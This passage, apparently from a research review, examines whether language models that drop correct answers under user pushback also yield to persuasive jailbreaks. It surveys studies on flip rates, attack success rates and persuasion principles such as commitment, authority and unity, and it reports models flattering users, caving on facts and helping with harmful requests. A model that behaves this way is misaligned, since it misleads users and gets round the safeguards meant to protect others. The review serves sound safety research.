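# Do models that give in to user pushback also give in to persuasive jailbreaks? Measuring the link across language models

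## What counts as caving to pushback and what counts as a successful jailbreak

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer factual questions, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. A model may drop a correct answer because the user objects to it, and it may carry out a request it would normally refuse because the user argues for it well. Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, calling the first sycophancy and treating the second as a type of jailbreaking. If the same models are prone to both, a simple test with trivia questions could give early warning of a safety problem, and training against one failure might reduce the other. If not, a model that keeps its correct answers when users object may still be easy to persuade to cause harm.

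Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year the Berlin Wall fell, and it answers 1989. The user replies that it was surely 1991, and the chatbot apologises and changes its answer to 1991. Now suppose another user asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account, and the chatbot declines. The user says that he teaches computer security, that the neighbour has agreed and that there is a family emergency, and the chatbot then helps him. In both cases the chatbot changes its response even though the user has offered nothing it could check.

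### Caving to pushback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants and found that they judged an argument more favourably when the user said they liked it, and often went along when a user credited a poem to the wrong poet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

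Capitulation is the narrower failure in the Berlin Wall conversation: the model abandons a correct factual answer after the user objects. Sharma and colleagues tested for it by asking a question, replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", letting the assistant respond and then asking for a final answer. The usual measure is the flip rate:

Flip rate = initially correct answers that turn wrong after pushback ÷ initially correct answers

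Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. They challenged each of its 159 correct answers in four different ways, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 266 of the 636 resulting conversations, a flip rate of 41.8%.

The denominator leaves out answers that were wrong to begin with, because a model that changes a wrong answer may be doing what it should. Some papers also report a looser figure that counts every change. An early study, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 changed 12.8% of all its answers when challenged. It changed 10.4% of its correct answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, and only the 10.4% is a flip rate as defined here. Whether pushback looks harmful can depend on which figure is used. When Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*,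 gave Qwen3-4B enough space to reason before giving a final answer, the model abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

To count as capitulation, a change of answer must also come without new information from the user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) calls giving up a correct answer in this way "unsupported yielding" and separates it from "rational updating", where a model corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence.

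A model can apologize when challenged without flipping, or changing its answer. Lee found that OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with some concession to the user but gave up only 19.7% of its right answers. Models also sometimes cave without switching to a wrong answer. Aamir and Bin Adil separately counted conversations in which a model withdrew its answer and didn't commit to another, which happened in 1.4% of conversations with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 8.2% with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. A strict flip rate excludes these cases, even though the model has caved in the ordinary sense of the word.

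### Persuasive jailbreaks and the attack success rate

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", for instance to get round a refusal. Many jailbreaks give the model no argument or reason to comply. Some add a string of odd text to the request, and others put the request into a computer encoding.

A persuasive jailbreak gives a model reasons to answer a request it would normally refuse, using ordinary persuasion such as appeals to authority, evidence or emotion. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classifies persuasion as a separate family of jailbreaks, with subgroups for logical argument, claimed authority, emotional appeals, urgency and coercion.

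Persuasive jailbreaks are the most suitable kind to compare with caving to pushback, because pushback on facts relies on much the same appeals. Aamir and Bin Adil challenged models' answers with bare doubt, a claim to expertise, an emotional complaint and the assertion that everyone else disagrees. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, took six techniques from earlier research on persuasion, including expert endorsement and appeals to fear or hope, and applied them to multiple-choice questions. Jailbreaks that encode the request have no counterpart in factual disputes, so a model's record against them is weak evidence about whether caving on facts goes with caving on refusals.

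The standard measure of jailbreaks is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = harmful requests that the model fulfils under attack ÷ harmful requests put to it under attack

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers calculate an attack success rate (ASR). They start from a list of plain harmful requests. A jailbreak method rewrites each request or changes the model's settings, and the model responds. A judge, which may be a person but is often another language model or a simple rule, then scores the response 1 if it meets the criteria for success on the original request and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest case, the ASR is the average of those scores. Every step involves a choice, so two ASRs can differ for reasons that have little to do with the models.

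Models fulfil some objectionable requests without any persuasion, so the effect of persuasion is the increase over that baseline. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models and found that classic principles of human influence raised compliance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the averages as 35.3% without the principles and 51.3% with them, so persuasion added 16 percentage points. Flip rates need the same correction, since models sometimes change an answer merely because someone asks again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replay each conversation without the user's objection and subtract the changes that still occur.

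Some tests fall between caving to pushback and being jailbroken. In *SPINE*, a benchmark by Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), a simulated user presses a model for up to 25 turns to accept either a false fact or a stereotype. A model that endorses the stereotype has failed more seriously than one that gets the date of the Berlin Wall wrong, but it has not carried out a harmful request. Tang and colleagues distinguish their test from jailbreaking because the simulated user is persistent and mistaken, and is not trying to extract forbidden output.

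### Why suspicion falls on preference training

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a model to predict text, fine-tuning it on examples of good responses, and then applying preference training, which pushes it towards responses that people, or models used in their place, rate highly. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the second model scores well. Agreeing with a user who objects and obliging a user who pleads are both ways to please, and there is evidence that human raters favour agreeable answers. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response among the considerations behind its reward signals, and says that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. It believes that its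 2025 changes, which included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Giving too much weight to pleasing the user could plausibly make a model more likely both to abandon correct answers and to comply with requests it should refuse.

The first half of that suspicion is disputed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training in OLMo 3 7B, a model Yang and colleagues also tested. The most likely explanation is that the tests count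 different behaviours as sycophantic. Neither result bears directly on jailbreaks.

### Correlation across models

Whether the same models fail in both ways is a question about correlation across models, where each model is one data point with two scores. The four models below are invented.

| Model | Flip rate (%) | ASR (%) | Refusals under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 85 |
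| C | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 30 |

The Pearson coefficient, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no linear relation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a model's flip rate, y is its ASR, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all models. For the models in the table, r = 0.94. Removing model D, which is extreme on both scores, lowers r to 0.50.

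The Spearman coefficient, ρ, ignores the size of the gaps and compares only the order of the models. When no two models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on one score and its rank on the other. Models B and C trade places between the two columns, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.80. That sounds strong, but four models can be put in only 24 orders, and 4 of those give a ρ of 0.80 or more. Chance alone would produce such a result one time in six.

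Huang and Zhang used Spearman coefficients to test whether the models that give in to one kind of pushback also give in to another. Their questions were moral judgements, so they measured whether models changed their verdicts, not whether they abandoned correct facts. Across ten models, the average correlation between rankings was 0.82 among three strengths of contrary opinion, 0.88 among three polite challenges that named no alternative, and −0.01 between the two kinds of pushback. A model that gave in to a stated opinion was therefore no more likely than any other to give in to a challenge that offered none. If two forms of pushback can be this unrelated, we can't assume that giving in to pushback is linked to giving in to jailbreaks.

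The sign of a correlation depends on whether higher scores mean better or worse behavior. The last column of the table holds the same information as the ASR column, but higher means safer, so its correlations with the flip rate are negative (−0.94 and −0.80). Reversing the flip rate as well would make them positive again. Published work mixes the two conventions, sometimes within one table. Tan and colleagues report accuracy after misleading persuasion, where higher is better, beside the flip rate, where lower is better. Laban and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.78 across ten models between how often a model changed its answers and the change in its accuracy. They recorded lost accuracy as a negative number, so the coefficient means that models that flipped more also lost more accuracy. When both scores are written as failure rates, a positive coefficient supports a link between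 capitulation and jailbreaks.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Caving to pushback and yielding to persuasive jailbreaks can "go together" in at least three senses, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The link can mean that both failures occur in the same response. Suppose a user who wants to get into a neighbour's email falsely insists that the law allows neighbours to open each other's accounts, and the chatbot accepts this and helps. To show that such cases form a pattern, researchers would score many replies for both failures and check whether harmful help is more common in the replies that accept a falsehood. They could do this with a single model, but the result would not show which models are weakest, and a third factor, such as a very long conversation, could cause both failures.

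A link between the two failures can also mean that models which rank high on one rank high on the other. Testing this correlation requires both scores for the same models, and for many more than four of them. Joint measurement, which applies the same kind of pressure and the same scoring to facts and to safety, gives the cleanest comparison. Even then, capability is a confound, because a more able model may both know its facts better and be better at recognizing a pretext. Both failure rates would then fall together even if the failures had little to do with each other. No published study appears to have correlated flip rates with persuasive-jailbreak success over a large set of models, so most of the evidence on this claim is indirect.

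The strongest claim is that one cause produces both failures. Correlations cannot establish this, so researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether both failures change. Lee ran this kind of test on a related question, whether abandoning right answers and repairing wrong ones come from a single tendency to change the answer. Altering the internal activity of Qwen3-4B cut its caving from 6.1% to zero and its repairs from 13.8% to 1.5%, as we would expect from a single tendency. However, the model gave those answers without any reasoning. In a separate test, Lee trained a simple classifier to recognise from a model's internal activity which wrong answers it would repair, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The classifier helped when replies were cut short, but once the models had room to finish their reasoning, it added no predictive value beyond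 their initial confidence.

A common cause may not show up in the rankings either. Two developers might start from equally pliable models, and one might then add far more refusal training. The two products would have similar flip rates but very different attack success rates, even though the same pliability caused every remaining failure.

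## The case for one shared weakness

The simplest explanation for both failures is that training makes models seek approval. In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) argue that a model trained to win users' approval is "susceptible to manipulation tactics designed to achieve compliance". They say that training on human ratings steers a model towards the rater's approval rather than towards truth or ethical judgement. On this view, a chatbot gives up truth for approval when it changes the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall, and ethical judgement when it helps a user get into a neighbour's email. Ackles and Whitson rely on a close reading of one jailbreak and compare no models, but other researchers have tested parts of the argument separately.

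### Raters reward agreement

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in human ratings of responses. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful response in each pair. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a statistical model to predict the human choices from the labels. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, though, as no single feature shifted the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.

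Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model that scored Claude 2's responses during training, using competing replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

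Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a tilt makes the trained model more sycophantic. In the standard idealised account, preference training reweights the responses the original model would have given:

new probability = original probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how strongly training favors higher-reward replies, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its replies, agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0, and β is 1. Agreement then has a weight of 0.20 × 2.72 = 0.54 against 0.80 for correction, so its share rises to 40%. If the model had agreed in only 1% of its replies, the same training would have raised that share to only 2.7%. A reward that favors agreement therefore amplifies a tendency the model already has, and it changes the model's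 behavior least when the model is already nearly certain to agree or nearly certain to correct.

The derivation holds for any behaviour, so it would also apply to helping with a well-argued harmful request if the reward favoured helping. The argument doesn't establish that it does, because Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with false claims. A reward model that favours agreement about facts might still strongly favour refusing a dangerous request.

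Preference training is probably not the only stage involved. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of small open models from five lineages, and its results help to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, already leaned towards an answer that someone endorsed in the question. But they mostly kept their answers when the user objected afterwards, while later versions gave them up more often. This change appeared after fine-tuning on example responses, before preference training. Preference training then weakened it in the Tülu 3 lineage and strengthened it in OLMo 2. If training creates the weakness, the cause is the whole process of turning a text predictor into an assistant, not just the use of human ratings.

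### Pleasing the user against refusing

The same process also teaches models to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that refusals fail partly because of competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two objectives against the third. To test this, they compared attacks on GPT-4 with versions altered to remove the supposed conflict. One attack succeeded on 22% of 32 harmful requests, but on only 6% after the change. Another attack's success rate fell from 25% to zero.

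These attacks used instructions, not appeals to sympathy or authority, and none of the three objectives is to please the user. To cover persuasion, the shared-weakness view has to treat following instructions as part of a wider disposition to be helpful. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the conflict as "be helpful" against "be safe", and gives a claimed educational or research purpose as an example of a framing that strengthens the first. On this reading, the user who says he teaches computer security has made answering him seem more helpful, while the possible harm to his neighbour is unchanged. Wei and colleagues thought the conflict came from the training objective and not from a lack of data or size, so they did not expect making models larger to resolve it.

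Wei and colleagues described a second way for refusals to fail, called mismatched generalisation, which has nothing to do with pleasing the user. Models learn many skills from their training text, and safety training covers only some of them. For example, GPT-4 could read requests written in a computer encoding but did not reliably refuse the harmful ones. Agreeableness might explain why persuasive jailbreaks work, but it probably doesn't explain why encoded ones do.

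### The same appeals on facts and on refusals

If both failures have one source, the same kinds of persuasion should cause both. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, asked five models simple factual questions and kept the ones each model answered correctly. They then argued for a wrong answer over up to four turns, using repetition or logical, credibility-based or emotional appeals. After each turn they asked the question again outside the recorded conversation, to check whether the model had changed its answer or was only agreeing outwardly. By the fourth turn, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7% of the questions and Llama 2 7B on 78.2%.

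A month later, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) used persuasion to get past models' refusals in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They drew 40 techniques, grouped into 13 strategies, from psychology, communication research, marketing and other fields. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 of their harmful requests when they asked plainly, but persuasion produced harmful answers in all 14 risk categories. *Guarding the Guardrails* later condensed the list into its own categories for persuasive jailbreaks. Tan and colleagues, who tested persuasion on both facts and safety, cite Zeng and Lin's paper as an account of how jailbreaks work.

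Similar kinds of persuasion were effective in the two studies, which have a researcher in common, Weiyan Shi. Across 20 pairings of a model with a set of factual questions, logical appeals worked best in 15 and credibility appeals in five. In the study of refusals, logical appeals and endorsements from authorities were among the most effective techniques, and threats were generally weak.

This agreement suggests that models are persuadable in similar ways on facts and on refusals, but not that they are eager to please. An eager-to-please model should be easy to sway with emotional appeals, which were never the most effective kind in Xu and colleagues' tests. Their logical and credibility appeals also contained invented evidence, so a model that changed its answer may have been deceived by a false claim about science, which is different from giving in to a user who merely objects.

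Three models appear in both studies, in the same or closely related versions. The table shows the share of each model's correct answers that persuasion overturned within four turns, and the share of 50 harmful requests that the model fulfilled within three rounds of persuasion. In each round, Zeng and colleagues tried up to 40 techniques on every request.

| Model | Correct answers overturned (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) |
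|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.7 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.1 | 86 |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.2 | 68 |

If one weakness caused both behaviors, we would expect exactly the reverse order. But three models are too few to show much, and the differences between them are small. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ by one harmful request, and after ten rounds all three models had fulfilled 92% to 94% of the requests. Differences in general ability may also have moved the two scores in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues found that models with more knowledge tended to resist misinformation better, whereas Zeng and colleagues suspected that more capable models understand persuasion better and so respond to it more.

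Anthropic's models also fit poorly with the idea of one shared weakness. Two early Claude models fulfilled none of the 50 requests within three rounds, yet Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3, a close relative, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. We would expect this from a very agreeable model, although admitting a mistake is not the same as changing an answer. The early Claude models also resisted nearly all the non-persuasive attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried, so strong general refusal training may have hidden any weakness to persuasion.

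### The Wharton experiments

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that ordinary persuasion weakens refusals, because it compared each persuasive appeal with a matched prompt that lacked it. In this preliminary Wharton School study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. One of the requests was only that the model insult the user.

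The 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues was a stricter follow-up with three models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). In every conversation, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances. They chose substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that compliance could rise or fall. They tested seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a coauthor of the study. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type. A language model graded each response as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

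The average increase of 16 percentage points concealed wide differences between principles:

| Principle | Control (%) | With persuasion (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to a smaller request first) | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23 | 45 | 22 |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | 7 |
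| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. In one of the larger increases, an appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication.

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they suggest two causes. Models learn from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours, and human raters then reward polite and cooperative replies. Both could plausibly also make a model defer to a user who disputes a fact.

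The results for individual principles only loosely fit this explanation. Liking, which covers praise and is the closest of the seven to flattery, had one of the smallest effects. Commitment had the largest, but it should make a model less likely to give in on factual questions, because staying consistent means keeping its first answer when the user objects. The average increase across the other six principles is about 12 points. Meincke and colleagues caution against ranking the principles because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each prompt.

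The study's main limitation for the question of a shared weakness is that it did not test how the same three models respond when a user disputes their correct answers to trivia questions. Its data therefore cannot show whether the model that was easiest to talk out of a refusal was also the quickest to abandon a correct answer.

### A common cause without agreeableness

Both failures could also arise because the model treats two versions of the same request differently, which has little to do with pleasing people. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) note in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that a model may respond well to a plain prompt but badly once the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. In sycophancy the cue is the user's opinion, and in a jailbreak it is the text wrapped around the harmful request.

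Irpan and colleagues tested part of this idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They recorded its internal activity on plain multiple-choice questions, then substituted that activity when the model processed the same questions with a wrong answer suggested. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the substitution. This shows that the cue affects the model while it is processing the prompt, which would also be true if the underlying problem were agreeableness. The test did not cover jailbreaks. Training models to ignore such cues reduced both sycophancy and jailbreaks, but in separate training runs.

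Yao and colleagues' results give the hypothesis more specific support. Before some questions, they added a sentence that mentioned a wrong option without endorsing it. This moved models towards that option at least half as far as a professor's endorsement did, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please someone. A user's insistence moved models furthest, as agreeableness would predict, but the order of the sources was much the same in base models, which had not been trained as assistants.

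The hypothesis is hard to apply because it is difficult to decide which cues are irrelevant. A professor's opinion is some evidence about a fact, and a user's job can make an unusual request legitimate. A model that ignored all such information would miss valid corrections and refuse people it should help. The hypothesis therefore fits pleading and doubt expressed without reasons better than it fits the logical appeals that worked well in both persuasion studies.

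### What a shared weakness predicts

Yao and colleagues explain a flip using two quantities. The lead is how strongly a model prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the user's message reduces that preference. The model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead. The same description applies to refusals, where the lead is the model's preference for refusing. If one weakness causes both failures, models that show a large push on factual questions should also show a large push on refusals. A model's lead may still differ between the two cases, because its knowledge determines the lead on factual questions and its refusal training determines the lead on refusals.

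If one weakness causes both behaviors, models that flip more often under pushback should also give in to persuasive jailbreaks more often. This correlation should be clearest among models with similar knowledge and similar refusal training. If it disappeared among models of equal ability, that would suggest that differences in capability caused it.

If agreeableness is the cause, the correlation with the flip rate should also be stronger for persuasive jailbreaks than for attacks that use computer encodings or strings of odd text, since the latter give the model no person to please. Under the irrelevant-cue hypothesis, vulnerability to the odd strings should also rise with the flip rate, because they are irrelevant cues too. Comparing the two correlations would help show which common cause better explains the link.

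Finally, training away one failure should reduce the other. A model trained to keep its correct answers when users object, using examples that contain no harmful requests, should also become harder to persuade into causing harm. Training against persuasive jailbreaks should likewise lower a model's flip rate on trivia. Researchers would need to check that the model still accepts valid corrections and helps with harmless requests, because a model that rejected every correction and request would pass both tests. If the flip rate fell sharply while persuasive jailbreaks worked as often as before, it would be hard to argue that one weakness explains most of both failures.

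## The case for two separate weaknesses

If eagerness to please explains both failures, it should first explain the various behaviours that researchers call sycophancy. A model that flatters its users should also take their side in arguments and give up correct answers when they object. The evidence that these behaviours occur in the same models is weak, so a test of any one of them is less likely to be a good substitute for a test of jailbreak risk.

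### Sycophancy tests that disagree

Syco-bench, a public benchmark, uses four tests to measure how far a model sides with the user against a friend, moves its position towards the user's, favours an idea because it came from the user, and plays along with delusions. Models differ a lot on each test, but a model's score on one does not predict its score on another well. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the tests, so scores on one test account for less than a tenth of the variation in scores on another (0.3² = 0.09).

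The benchmark's website gives two possible reasons. The tests may capture independent aspects of sycophancy, or some of them may not measure sycophancy well. The results could also be noisy, since a test that ranks the same models differently on each run can't correlate strongly with anything. None of the four tests measures capitulation, so flip rates could still correlate with jailbreak success even if the four tested behaviours don't correlate with each other.

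Part of the trouble is that researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found it applied to agreeing with false claims, endorsing opinions, praising the user and withholding criticism. They call this construct fragmentation, because one label covers behaviours that differ in form, likely cause and measurement. They also asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. Almost all the experts considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it includes. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging all the ratings produced a very stable order, with capitulation rated most sycophantic.

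This disagreement can change how models rank. SycEval measures whether models change their answers to mathematical and medical questions after a rebuttal, while ELEPHANT measures whether they validate users and avoid challenging them when giving advice. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

The reversal is less striking than it sounds, because SycEval's three models all had rates between 57% and 62%. About three-quarters of the changes SycEval counted were from a wrong answer to a right one, so its ranking is not a ranking of flip rates. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, adds that the benchmark varies the timing and strength of its pushback at the same time.

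*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) tested something closer to capitulation. Models that read medical images first answered correctly and then faced one of several kinds of pressure to reconsider. Those that gave in to an expert's correction also tended to give in to emotional pressure (r = 0.74), but they tended to hold up better against mimicry, which relies less on overt social influence (r = −0.51). Huang and Zhang found a similar split between stated opinions and bare challenges. A model's rank on flip rate may therefore depend heavily on the kind of pushback the tester chose.

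Defenders of a shared weakness can reply that a common factor may exist alongside specific ones. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots' replies. People's ratings fell into three groups (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), yet chatbots set up to be sycophantic scored higher on all three. This shows that one change can raise all three, but not that they rise and fall together in ordinary models. The medical results also give the shared view some support, because expert and emotional appeals, which are common in persuasive jailbreaks, were among the pressures that did go together.

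### Separate behaviours inside the model

Correlations between tests can't show whether two behaviours have the same cause. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for causes by altering models' internal activity. They studied agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and exaggerated praise of the user. For each behaviour they calculated a direction:

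direction = average activity when the behaviour occurs − average activity when it doesn't

They then added a multiple of that direction to the model's activity while it answered, a technique called steering. If one mechanism produced all three behaviours, steering one should also have changed the others. In Qwen3-30B, steering agreement with false claims changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by about 1 point. The behaviours were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

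This is good evidence that a model can show either flattery or agreement without the other, but weaker evidence that training will keep them separate. As Vennemeyer and colleagues explain, a direction calculated from mixed examples of sycophancy can shift several kinds at once, and preference training may do the same.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared caving on facts with caving on opinions. In the factual conversations, a model corrected a user's false claim, then either held firm or gave in after pushback. In the opinion conversations, it took a neutral position, then either kept it or endorsed the user's view. They trained a classifier to recognise one kind of caving from a model's internal activity and tested it on both kinds. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

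| Classifier trained on | Classifier tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a classifier trained on one kind of caving (on facts or on opinions) worked nearly as well on the other. In Llama, it lost much of its accuracy, and steering results differed between the models in the same way. Whether sycophancy is one trait may therefore depend on the model. If caving on facts and caving on opinions can be separate in Llama, caving on facts and abandoning refusals could be too, although the study did not compare those.

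*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) traced which internal connections in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, build up the directions for refusal and sycophancy. For refusal, 699 of about 261,000 connections were enough to recover 98.8% of the signal. For sycophancy, one version of the direction needed 16,451 connections to pass the researchers' 85% threshold, and no connected network they tried passed it for the other version. The contrast suggests that refusal has a more compact mechanism, but a small network could still lie inside a larger one. The sycophancy in this experiment also came from instructions to be sycophantic, not from a user's objections.

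### Refusals have their own training

Developers can teach refusal with examples of harmful requests and firmness on facts with examples of mistaken users, and the two sets need not overlap. Irpan and colleagues, for instance, selected their best sycophancy training runs by how well the models avoided suggested wrong answers and how accurate they remained on multiple-choice questions. They selected their jailbreak runs by how well the models resisted harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. A developer working this way could strengthen refusals without finding out whether the model still abandons correct answers when users dispute them.

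Some results from Google's models fit this account. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored eight versions of Gemini for sycophancy from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.27 when users demanded praise and 1.72 when users asked for help with unethical acts. Heavier training against harmful requests would produce such a gap. But a Gemini model was the main judge, and the two sets of prompts may not have pressed the models equally hard.

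A training experiment gives more direct support. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models on flattering and over-agreeable answers, and used a form of steering during training to limit how much of this behaviour the models learned. In the smallest model, steering left sycophancy 43 points lower than ordinary training on the same answers did, but the model also refused plainly worded harmful requests 7.1 points less often. Across the three models, sycophancy did not reliably predict how often they refused such requests.

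Separate training is compatible with a shared weakness, because refusal training may increase a model's lead (its initial preference for refusing) without making it less susceptible to pressure. But if refusal training varies enough between developers, a flip rate will be of little use for predicting which models are easy to jailbreak, even if both weaknesses have a common cause.

### Requests that safety training missed

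The shared-weakness view concerns only persuasive attacks, so encoded requests, which succeed through what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation, aren't evidence against it. However, persuasive attacks may exploit gaps in safety training too. As Wang and colleagues note, any finite set of refusal examples leaves other requests unseen. A model trained to refuse blunt requests to break into an email account may not recognise the same request when it comes from a security teacher describing a family emergency.

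Language is one such gap. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) applied six persuasion techniques to 300 harmful questions and translated the resulting prompts into four Indian languages. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English text, fulfilled 68.3% of the requests in Hindi, 26.2% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. Its rates were lower in Bengali and Punjabi even though earlier research had found that safety training done mostly in English often fails to carry over to other languages. The most likely explanation is that the model was too weak in those two languages to give useful harmful answers. The success rate of persuasive attacks can therefore vary almost threefold within one model for reasons unrelated to its tendency to please users.

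The two views differ on what happens when persuasion works. On the shared view, the model recognises the harm and helps anyway to satisfy the user. On the separate view, the persuasive framing stops it from recognising the harm, or convinces it that the request is legitimate. Attack success rates can't distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues say that researchers would need an independent measure of whether the model recognised the request as harmful.

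They did run a test in which the harm stayed obvious, adding to each harmful request a short passage that praised the model, expressed trust, dependence or disappointment, and urged it to comply. After ordinary training on sycophantic answers, their largest model's refusal rate on these requests fell by 27.7 percentage points. Limiting the sycophancy it learned recovered about 95% of that drop. This favours a shared weakness when the user applies social pressure, although the results for plain requests favour separate ones. But the added passages also told the model to comply, so it may have become more obedient rather than more eager to please. In addition, the researchers measured sycophancy as excessive flattery and validation, not as abandoning correct answers.

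Models also differ in which appeals work best on them (Feng, Wu and colleagues, *PsychJail*, 2026; Mondal and colleagues), so a general susceptibility to persuasion can't be the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, since the same technique was least effective on all five models that Mondal and colleagues tested.

### What separate weaknesses predict

If the weaknesses are separate, any correlation between flip rates and persuasive attack success rates must come from something else, such as general ability. A partial correlation removes the part of the link that a third score can explain:

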